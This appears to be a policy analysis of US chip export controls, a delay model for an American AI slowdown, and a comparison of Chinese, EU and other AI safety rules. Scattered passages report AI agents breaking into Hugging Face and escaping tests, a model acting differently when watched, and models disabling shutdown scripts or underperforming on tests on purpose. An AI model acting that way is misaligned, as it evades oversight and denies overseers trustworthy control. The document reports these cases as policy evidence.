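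The best-known case under investigation is that of Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. According to The Tech Portal, it bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years and denies diverting any to China. If each chip cost $40,000, including a share of the server's price, that would be about 120,000 chips.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for records until May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. No public finding shows how many of Megaspeed's chips, if any, reached China, so the case is better evidence of slow enforcement than of the scale of smuggling.

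### Shortages and weak demand for the H200

Chinese developers say they lack compute. In its technical report on V3.2, published in December 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. This explanation is plausible, although DeepSeek has an interest in giving a flattering one.

Chinese companies' behaviour is more convincing evidence. According to The Tech Portal, Reuters reported on 12 November 2026 that they were trying to reserve capacity in foreign data centres before an expected American rule. They would have had little reason to hurry if they had enough good chips at home.

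Weak demand for the H200 seems to contradict this. AsiaOne reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC there had been a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to the country's effort to develop its own chips. He gave no sales figures and was defending the administration's controls. The long list of licence conditions may also have discouraged buyers. Until November, a company that wanted better chips than the H200 could also rent Blackwells abroad.

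Sales after February 2027 should help distinguish between these explanations. If Chinese companies lose their rented Blackwells and then order many more H200s, renting was probably the main reason for the weak demand. If orders stay low, either Chinese chips have become good enough or Beijing is discouraging purchases to protect domestic chipmakers.

### China's own chips

Huawei's Ascend chips are the best-known Chinese AI chips, but estimates of their output differ. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its main Ascend model in 2026. Kessler was defending his own controls and Bloomberg was reporting a company's plan, so neither figure shows how many working chips Huawei has delivered.

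Chinese chips can already train large models. In 2025 Huawei researchers reported training Pangu Ultra, a 135-billion-parameter model, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 Ascend chips. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly twice Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5. The result comes from the chips' manufacturer, and it doesn't show that other developers could do the same as quickly or as cheaply.

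Pony.ai, a Chinese self-driving company, values the flexibility of locally made chips but does not yet consider their cost-effectiveness ideal, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Bessent said Chinese chips were "probably many years behind", but he gave no measurements. The number of chips produced may matter more than the quality of each one, because a developer with cheap electricity can use a larger number of weaker chips. The equipment and memory controls restrict how many chips Huawei can make, so they are at least as important as the limits on Nvidia's sales.

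### Whether the controls lengthen the lag

Export controls almost certainly leave Chinese developers with less compute than they would otherwise have, but how much this slows their progress is harder to judge. Epoch's figures suggest that Kimi K2.5 used one-eleventh as much compute as GPT-5. If the compute used for leading models grows fivefold a year, that gap is equivalent to about 18 months. Yet Chinese models are only about six months behind in capability. Better training methods, published research and distillation probably explain much of the difference.

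On the same assumption, halving a Chinese developer's compute would put it another five months behind in compute. The effect on capability would probably be smaller, perhaps two months if the capability lag stayed in the same proportion to the compute lag. This estimate is rough, because a severe shortage could do disproportionately more harm than a mild one. Developers also need compute to serve paying customers and for reinforcement learning, which distillation cannot fully replace.

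The historical evidence is inconclusive. According to Epoch's data, Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, even though the United States tightened its controls several times. Critics can reasonably say that the controls have failed to widen the gap. Supporters can answer that China might have caught up without them, and that Chinese companies could rent or smuggle many of the chips they were not allowed to buy. The supporters' case is somewhat stronger, because the leaders have been spending much more on compute each year, so a follower needs more chips just to keep pace.

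Export controls do little to restrict models that already exist. A model with public weights can run on chips already installed around the world, and small groups of attackers need far fewer than 750 chips. Export controls are therefore the wrong tool for keeping last year's capabilities from criminals. They are better suited to delaying a competitor's next large training run.

### Whether the controls speed up a separate supply chain

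Opponents argue that the controls guarantee customers for Huawei. Chinese developers that could rely on Nvidia might not bother to rewrite their software for Huawei's Ascend chips, but those that expect to lose access have to. Once they switch, Washington loses influence over them. Nvidia, which has a direct financial interest, lobbied against the November rule, arguing that it would backfire on the United States, according to The Tech Portal.

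The argument is persuasive about demand but less so about supply. Chinese developers are more willing to buy from Huawei than they were in 2022, but Huawei still needs machines and memory to fill their orders. Beijing also had reasons to want its own chip industry before the controls began, so relaxing them now is unlikely to make it abandon the effort. Selling older chips such as the H200 is a compromise that keeps some Chinese buyers using American software, but each sale also eases their chip shortage.

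The controls also burden America's partners. Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the November rule, so those without separate approval faced immediate disruption, according to Holland & Knight. Companies in the five named countries may look for other suppliers if licences are slow. Few alternatives are available in large quantities so far, but that could change if Huawei exports more.

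### Effect on negotiations with Beijing

China's foreign ministry said on 17 November that the new rule violated understandings between the two countries, VOA reported. Beijing also threatened countermeasures if Washington went ahead. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. The Chinese summary of the meeting called for more coordination on AI safety but did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI.

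The Shenzhen meeting is evidence against the claim that chip controls make talks on AI safety impossible. It is weaker evidence that the controls do no harm, since the rule had just taken effect and Beijing gives up little by making general statements. China may be less willing to let inspectors count its chips if it expects Washington to use the results to tighten the controls. On the other hand, the controls let Washington promise easier licences in return for safety commitments, though Beijing might doubt that the promise would last.

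### The November declaration by the United States and its partners

On 15 November, the day before BIS released its rule, EconoTimes relayed a Financial Times report that the United States and eight partners had agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China. The agreement is almost certainly the San Francisco Declaration, signed the same day. The count of nine governments appears to be one short, since the published text names ten. The declaration imposes no duties concerning model safety.

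Japan and South Korea signed, which gives the group influence over chipmaking equipment and memory. But the Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, did not sign. Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, four of the five countries that BIS considers most likely to let chips be diverted, did not sign either. Singapore, the fifth, did sign, and a day later BIS announced that companies there would need licences for advanced American chips unless they had a US headquarters or parent.

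## Estimating what a slowdown by US companies alone would achieve

Amodei believes American companies could slow down without an agreement with China, but by no more than the length of their lead. If they slow by more, he expects Chinese projects that kept going at full speed to overtake them. Qian quotes this prediction from Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

Amodei wants companies to pace AI development rather than halt it. They would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. One of his reasons is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now do more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. He also fears a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in by more capable agents, which he thinks could take over the internet's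 computers within 6 to 12 months. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability.

His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and those countries' governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. The first two steps do not require China's cooperation, and Anthropic has already committed to the first. Their value depends partly on how long American companies could slow down before Chinese developers caught up.

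### An illustrative model of the delay

The following simple model is a rough illustration, not a forecast. Suppose American companies lead Chinese developers by L months, and both normally make one month of progress per month, so the lead stays constant. Suppose also that a share d of the Chinese developers' progress depends on new American progress, for example because they distil new American models.

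1. The American companies stop completely, so their speed falls from 1 to 0.
2. The Chinese developers lose the share of their progress that depended on the Americans, so their speed falls from 1 to 1 − d.
3. The gap shrinks by 1 − d months every month, so it takes L/(1 − d) months to close.

If US companies have a 6-month lead and d = 0, Chinese developers catch up after 6 months, which is Amodei's limit. If d = 0.4, Chinese developers progress at 60% of their previous speed and take 10 months to catch up.

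Companies that slow down without stopping gain the same delay as if they had stopped, but over a longer time. If the Americans continue at speed p, the Chinese speed is (1 − d) + dp, and the gap shrinks by (1 − d)(1 − p) months every month. At half speed, with L = 6 and d = 0.4, that is 0.3 months every month, so the lead lasts 20 months. By then the Americans are 10 months behind their original schedule.

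The table gives the delay for leads of 4, 6 and 9 months. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 lags by 4 months on cyber tasks, and 6 months is a reasonable figure for general capabilities. The 9-month lead comes from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which adds two months to Epoch AI's average of seven because American companies often delay releasing their best models.

| American lead | d = 0 | d = 0.4 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 |
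|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 7 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9 months | 9 months | 15 months | 18 months | 36 months |

Amodei's extra year or two therefore requires d to be between 0.5 and 0.75 with a six-month lead, or between 0.25 and about 0.63 with a nine-month lead.

Each of these delays would use up the whole lead. If Washington insists on staying m months ahead, the available delay falls to (L − m)/(1 − d). At d = 0.4, keeping 3 months of a 6-month lead would allow a 5-month delay.

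A slowdown could also delay misuse. If d = 0.4 and American companies halted completely, Chinese developers would need 10 months instead of 6 to match today's best American models. Hospitals and companies would then have four more months to prepare for open-weight models of that quality, but they would get no extra time if d = 0.

### How much Chinese progress depends on American progress

Nobody has measured d, and the nearest evidence concerns the size of the gap between American and Chinese developers. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese developers are six to seven months behind but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. This relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a sixteenfold advantage in compute should produce a lead of about 13 months and that distillation closes about half of that gap. Chinese developers may gain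 a little more by buying training data that has become cheaper, reading published research or stealing secrets.

A developer that always stays 6 months behind moves exactly as fast as one that always stays 13 months behind, so we can't infer from the size of the gaps that d is about a half.

An estimate of research speed is a better input for the model. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) suggests that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Working alone, the Chinese laboratory would then progress at about 53% of the American speed. Since the lag has not been growing steadily, the other 47% presumably comes from outside the laboratory, most obviously from American work. A d of 0.47 would give a delay of about 11 months. But Parrack offers the 1.9 only as a rough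 figure, and some of the 47% may come from better methods that Chinese developers found themselves.

A bigger problem is that the model assumes Chinese developers lose help as soon as the Americans slow down. In practice they could keep distilling the American models already on sale, at least until they matched them. If the help instead shrinks in proportion to the gap, then after a complete US halt, Chinese developers would close a six-month lead in less than 8 months rather than 10 when d = 0.4. When d = 0.75, they would close it in 11 months rather than 24.

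A mild slowdown looks much better under this assumption. If American companies continued at 80% of their normal speed, with d = 0.4, their lead would shrink towards 3 months and stay there, because Chinese developers would then have only half as much to copy and would also move at 80%. This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that limits on compute or on automated AI research would shrink the American lead substantially but probably not eliminate it.

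Some of the measures Amodei recommends for protecting the lead could also reduce d. If American companies blocked distillation, Chinese developers would fall further behind, but their later progress would depend less on new American models. Raising the lead from 6 to 9 months while cutting d from 0.4 to 0.1 would leave the available delay unchanged at 10 months. The measures would still help keep some lead in reserve.

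American companies could instead keep building at full speed and wait longer before releasing each model. Chinese developers would then have fewer new models to distil, so the true gap might hardly change. But this would not slow capability growth inside American laboratories, where OpenAI's agents were running when they broke into Hugging Face.

The model also leaves out sudden jumps. If a Chinese developer made a discovery worth three months of progress, a six-month lead would shrink to three months, and at d = 0.4 the available delay would fall from 10 months to 5. A secret Chinese project could have the same effect without the US government knowing. Recursive self-improvement makes both worries more serious, since a follower that automated its research first might then progress much faster than the model assumes. Nathan Lambert makes a related objection in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, that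 nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers "pacing" to "pause".

### How racing affects safety

A lead also affects how careful a company can be without falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

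A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick, a situation economists call a Nash equilibrium.

The table uses the paper's formulas with e = 1 and µ = 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as cutting precautions.

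| Number of teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

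Knowing rivals' progress also tends to increase the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. It is always safest when no team knows even its own capability. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than for each to know only its own.

When capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, e, up to a maximum of 1. This resembles Amodei's claim, since a longer lead lets the leader be more careful. But halving the enmity raises safety as much as doubling the lead. A lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 at e = 1 and 0.6 at e = 0.5. Chip controls that doubled both the lead and the enmity would leave the leader no safer.

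The model describes a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Real companies release models every few months, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though no company had won a race. The model's result on information is also a poor argument for secrecy today, because published rankings already show roughly who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

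In a newer model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, the harm from losing control of AI can exceed the value of winning. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower races to overtake it. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, that outcome ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, and reducing its supply of chips does not end it. If so, persuading Beijing that the danger is real may do more to bring about a slowdown than another round of export controls.

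### The debate in the United States

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed Amodei's proposal, saying "we need to pace the frontier", according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He worries that people could lose control of AI systems and that one person or company could gain too much power, as Kumari reported in *AI slow down* (2026).

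President Trump opposes slowing down because he believes the United States has to keep its lead over China. Kumari, citing Reuters, quotes him saying "whoever wins AI wins". *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium and that AI companies can regulate themselves. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, estimated the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", 80,000 Hours reported.

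Johnson is right about a moratorium with no end date, because in the delay model it would eventually eliminate the American lead for any d below 1. His argument is much weaker against the slowdown Amodei proposed. A two-month halt would shorten the lead by at most two months, leaving American companies about four months ahead. Sacks's point is harder to dismiss, because even a short slowdown has some downside.

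How much losing the US lead would matter depends on what happens when China catches up. If the first country to reach some level of AI gains a decisive advantage, as Trump's remark implies, even a small chance of losing the lead may be unacceptable. If a country benefits mainly from using AI widely, a tie matters less. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times China's compute and could therefore run about nine times as much AI even if both had equally good models. That advantage depends on export controls continuing to work, and it matters little for a single cyberattack that needs only a few chips.

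Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of one to two years, and that safety rules would shorten that lead too little to matter. The argument is a good reply to complaints about routine testing, but it is less convincing for a slowdown of a year or more, since Chinese models are only about six months behind despite the gap in compute.

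Qian doubts that any lead will feel large enough. On a visit to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would make the United States more comfortable with pacing, but nobody could say how large a lead would be enough. In the delay model, this means that m, the lead that Washington wants to keep, rises with L. If the lead grows from 6 to 9 months and officials then decide they need all 9, the available delay is still zero. The government could avoid this by fixing m in advance, for example by announcing that American companies may slow down whenever CAISI measures a lead of more than four months. Without such a commitment, Qian seems likely to be right.

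### The replies from China

On 14 September, the state newspaper China Daily called the American proposal "self-serving" and compared it to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Ma Jihua, a telecom expert, told Qi that no company would really slow down and that each wanted the others to.

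These critics have a point about Amodei's wider plan, because he also wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, both of which would hold Chinese developers back. But their criticism does not apply to the slowdown itself, because in the delay model, American companies that slow down on their own lose some of their lead unless Chinese progress depends entirely on theirs.

Chinese officials share some of Amodei's concern. On the day of the China Daily editorial, an official standards body published an updated safety framework that described a tendency towards recursive self-improvement in AI. It called for vigilance about whether the technology might develop beyond human control. However, the framework is weak evidence that Chinese officials would slow their own companies.

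At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, senior Chinese experts also rejected a general slowdown, as Kanchwala reported in *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (2026). Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategies, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation, and called for mandatory incident reporting.

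Gao's exception could cover some forms of recursive self-improvement, so he may be closer to Amodei than his slogan suggests. But Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross its limits. A rule aimed only at such systems might therefore take effect too late. Gong's reliance on market forces is less persuasive, because customers and investors tend to reward whoever releases the best model first.

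Neither man gave any sign that Chinese developers would slow down because American ones had. The delay model therefore correctly treats Chinese progress as slowing only to the extent that it depends on American work. For a larger effect, the Chinese government would also have to choose to slow development.

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have tried something like a slowdown on a small scale. The table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, both from 2026, and on reports by Axios, the Press Trust of India and Reuters.

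| Company | When | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | A few weeks |
| Anthropic | August | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
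| OpenAI | September | All other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | Late September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date announced when the company shelved it |

These pauses were narrower than the slowdown Amodei described. Each company acted alone, usually after an accident or a worrying test result, and its American competitors could keep training. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) argues that no company wants to slow down first, because a rival can use every week of delay to win customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI's safety framework allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In the race model, this means a rival's carelessness can lower the leader's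 safety level.

Both chief executives say that restraint hurt their companies commercially. According to Kanchwala, Altman said that slower internal development had weakened his company's competitive position. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes a later essay in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead. Neither company has published figures that would let outsiders check these claims.

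Parrack suspects that a steadier pace might cause little or no overall delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. If slower work had prevented those setbacks, OpenAI might have progressed just as quickly with fewer accidents. This is plausible, but a slower company might have had the same accidents later.

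The August pause also shows that extra time does not guarantee a clear answer about safety. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It wrote much less when told that someone was reading its reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Giving researchers time to investigate reduces the risk only if the company acts on what they find.

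There is no clear sign that foreign developers gained from the pauses. The Chinese lag in late 2026 was close to its earlier average, although the two figures come from different tests. The gap narrowed on LiveBench but widened on the Artificial Analysis index.

An effect this small would be almost impossible to detect. Even if every leading American company had stopped for two weeks and d were zero, the lag would have shrunk by only half a month, while recent estimates of the lag range from four to eight months. A three-month pause by all of them would shrink the lag by 3 months if d were zero and by 1.8 months if d were 0.4, so an evaluator that used the same tests before and after the pause might be able to estimate d.

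## Checking which rules foreign developers already face

A developer that hasn't signed an American pledge still has to obey the law wherever it offers its models. The table compares the Accord with the main rules and pledges elsewhere as of early December 2026.

| Duty | Legal force | Who checks | Does it address catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Accord: control dangerous abilities and behaviour, audit the controls, report to the board | Voluntary | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | Yes, especially cyber, biological and chemical risks |
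| China, generative AI measures: register public services, pass a security assessment, control content | Binding | The internet regulator | Barely |
| China, Safety Governance Framework 3.0: guard against a long list of risks, including loss of control | Guidance | Nobody directly | Yes |
| China, company commitments: set up safety teams, test models, be transparent | Voluntary | Nobody with power to enforce them | Partly |
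| EU, all general-purpose models: document the model, respect copyright, summarise the training data | Binding, with fines | The European Commission | No |
| EU, models with systemic risk: test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Binding, with fines | The European Commission, which can run its own tests | Yes |
| South Korea: manage the risks of the largest models | Binding, with small fines | The science ministry | Partly |
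| Japan: cooperate with government AI policy | No fines | The government | Not specifically |

### China's rules for public AI services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and complete a security assessment before launch. After launch, it must keep illegal content out of the answers, protect users and label AI-generated material. Regulators can also inspect a service's training data and algorithms, as Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, pointed out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

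TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, describes the assessment. The company assembles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of personal or commercial rights. None specifically covers a model's ability to break into a network or help someone make a pathogen.

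The Measures do not apply to companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese laboratory's agents escaped during internal testing, as OpenAI's did in July, the Measures would not have required anyone to examine the model beforehand. Chinese models are capable of similar behaviour. In August, Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a test environment at UK AISI, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

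The Measures also do little about open weights, because the duties fall on whoever provides the service. They did not prevent Z.ai from releasing GLM-5.2, which never refused any of CAISI's ten exploit-building tasks. China had new AI export controls by late October 2026, but Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, judged in its newsletter *AI Safety in China* that they would not end open-weight releases. The analyst Kendra Schaefer discussed a major security incident as the one thing that could change Beijing's approach to such releases, in the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*.

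Many of China's newer AI rules protect consumers. For example, the final rules on human-like AI services ban AI partners for minors, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. A policy issued in May 2026 is closer to the Accord's concerns. It requires developers of AI agents, which can plan and carry out multi-step tasks, to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. According to The Standard's version of the same Reuters report on loss of control, China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. If the standard sets testable limits on what agents may do, it could be stronger than the Accord, which lets each company choose its own controls.

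### The September framework and the planned AI law

On 14 September 2026, China's cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, published the third version of its AI safety framework under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the 2024 version, the committee accepted that a future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence.

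TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) covers dangers that have already appeared as well as future ones. Besides its warning about recursive self-improvement, it describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed badly when they recognised a test, or broke out of isolation and attacked real systems to improve their scores. It also warns that outsiders cannot easily audit the safeguards in closed models and that users can remove safeguards from open models.

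An appendix on agents recommends giving each one its own identity and only the permissions it needs, requiring human approval for high-risk actions, and cancelling its credentials when it is no longer in use. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을* compared this to how a company manages its staff. A developer could adopt these precautions immediately.

However, the committee defines safety much more broadly than the Accord. Its list of risks includes illegal political content and foreign export controls that cut off chip supplies. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warned that key parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A Chinese company could therefore work hard on "safety" without making its model any less useful to a hacker.

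The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. Zhao noted that it asks developers to check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no right of access. Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told a Chinese broadcaster that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, according to 华侨网's *人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). This happened with TC260-003, a technical document that companies in practice had to meet to register a chatbot. The framework may matter most as an early draft of later requirements. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* observed that after its generative AI rules, the CAC had preferred updating the framework to issuing new binding rules.

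China still has no comprehensive AI law. According to Kanchwala, Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, which would build on existing rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Chinese experts have written their own draft laws, but the government has given no date for passing one. Until it publishes a text, nobody can say whether the law will cover models that a laboratory uses only internally.

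### Safety commitments by Chinese companies

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu (Z.ai), signed AI safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about what their models can do, and support research on frontier risks. DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the Seoul commitments, so on paper the Chinese text covers two important developers that the Seoul text does not.

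Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the United States. Their promises do look alike, but no regulator can fine a company for breaking them. Nobody appears to have scored the Chinese companies against each promise, as Wang and colleagues did for the White House commitments.

The available evidence of compliance is mixed at best. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, tested AI coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China. CAICT also offers wider safety assessments, but registration is voluntary, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, so a company that expects a poor result can stay away.

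### What Chinese developers publish about dangerous capabilities

Concordia AI's 2026 report on AI safety in China examined ten leading Chinese developers. Only five had published safety test results alongside any model in the previous year, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). This standard was easy to meet, because one set of results with one model was enough. The other five may have tested their models privately, but outsiders cannot check.

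Safety test results are often little help in judging catastrophic risk. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, for example, DeepSeek reported how often the model gave harmful answers and how easily users could get around its safeguards. It did not report whether R1 would make a novice significantly better at producing a biological weapon. DeepSeek's December 2026 release policy could lead to more useful reports if the company publishes its risk ratings.

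Interest in safety research is growing faster than disclosure. Concordia found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. These papers can help any developer, but they are weak evidence that Alibaba or Moonshot uses the methods they describe.

Concordia also tests models itself, so its findings don't depend on company reports. When it launched its monitoring platform, its risk index combined scores for what a model can do in a dangerous field and how well its safeguards work. A model can therefore score as riskier even as its refusals improve. In the first quarter of 2026, Concordia found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. It had released a new version of the platform in July, so changes in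 method may explain part of the rise.

### The AI Safety Index

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, is the most detailed public comparison of companies' safety practices. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

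| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The risk assessment column is the most relevant because it covers tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of whether a model helps people cause harm, and testing by outsiders. Every company from outside the United States got an F in it. The five Accord signatories average 1.78 overall, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. But signing the Accord is a poor guide to how careful an individual company is, since xAI scored lower overall than both Z.ai and Alibaba.

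Some of the gap may come from companies not answering the institute's survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer it, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and they hold four of the bottom five places in the ranking. Z.ai did answer, and reviewers credited it with some incident-response arrangements. The experts also chose how much weight to give each indicator, so small differences such as 0.88 against 0.87 are not meaningful.

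The institute found that the Chinese companies had published no full safety framework and that their ratings largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative. If so, the law is making these companies somewhat safer than they would choose to be. But an F for risk assessment is also consistent with the law, which calls for much more testing for harmful answers than for dangerous abilities.

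### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign models

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and even if the model is free of charge. If Moonshot lets people in Germany download Kimi's weights as part of its business, the Act can cover that release just as it covers a paid service from OpenAI.

Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models released before then, providers have until August 2027 to comply. None of these duties requires a provider to find out whether its model could help someone attack a power grid.

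Providers of models with "systemic risk" have stricter duties. They must test their models (including by simulating attacks on them), reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that the model is not dangerous enough to qualify.

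Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 used 58% of the threshold amount of computing, so the presumption would not apply to it. Huawei's Pangu Ultra would be slightly over the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above it. This power matters for Chinese developers, which have learned to get strong results from less computing.

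The provider of an open-weight model does not have to supply the technical documentation or appoint a representative in the EU if the licence lets people freely use, alter and share the model. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, and it loses the exemption if the model has systemic risk. Under Commission guidelines, a licence limited to non-commercial use does not qualify, which would exclude Cohere's Command A Reasoning. GLM-5.3 might not qualify either, because its licence places a condition on the largest providers.

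A developer can try to avoid the EU AI Act by keeping its model out of Europe. Tencent has released several of its Hunyuan models under licences that exclude the EU, the UK and South Korea. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the EU market can become responsible for the model as its provider. This rule protects European customers reasonably well but does not prevent a criminal from downloading the model's files.

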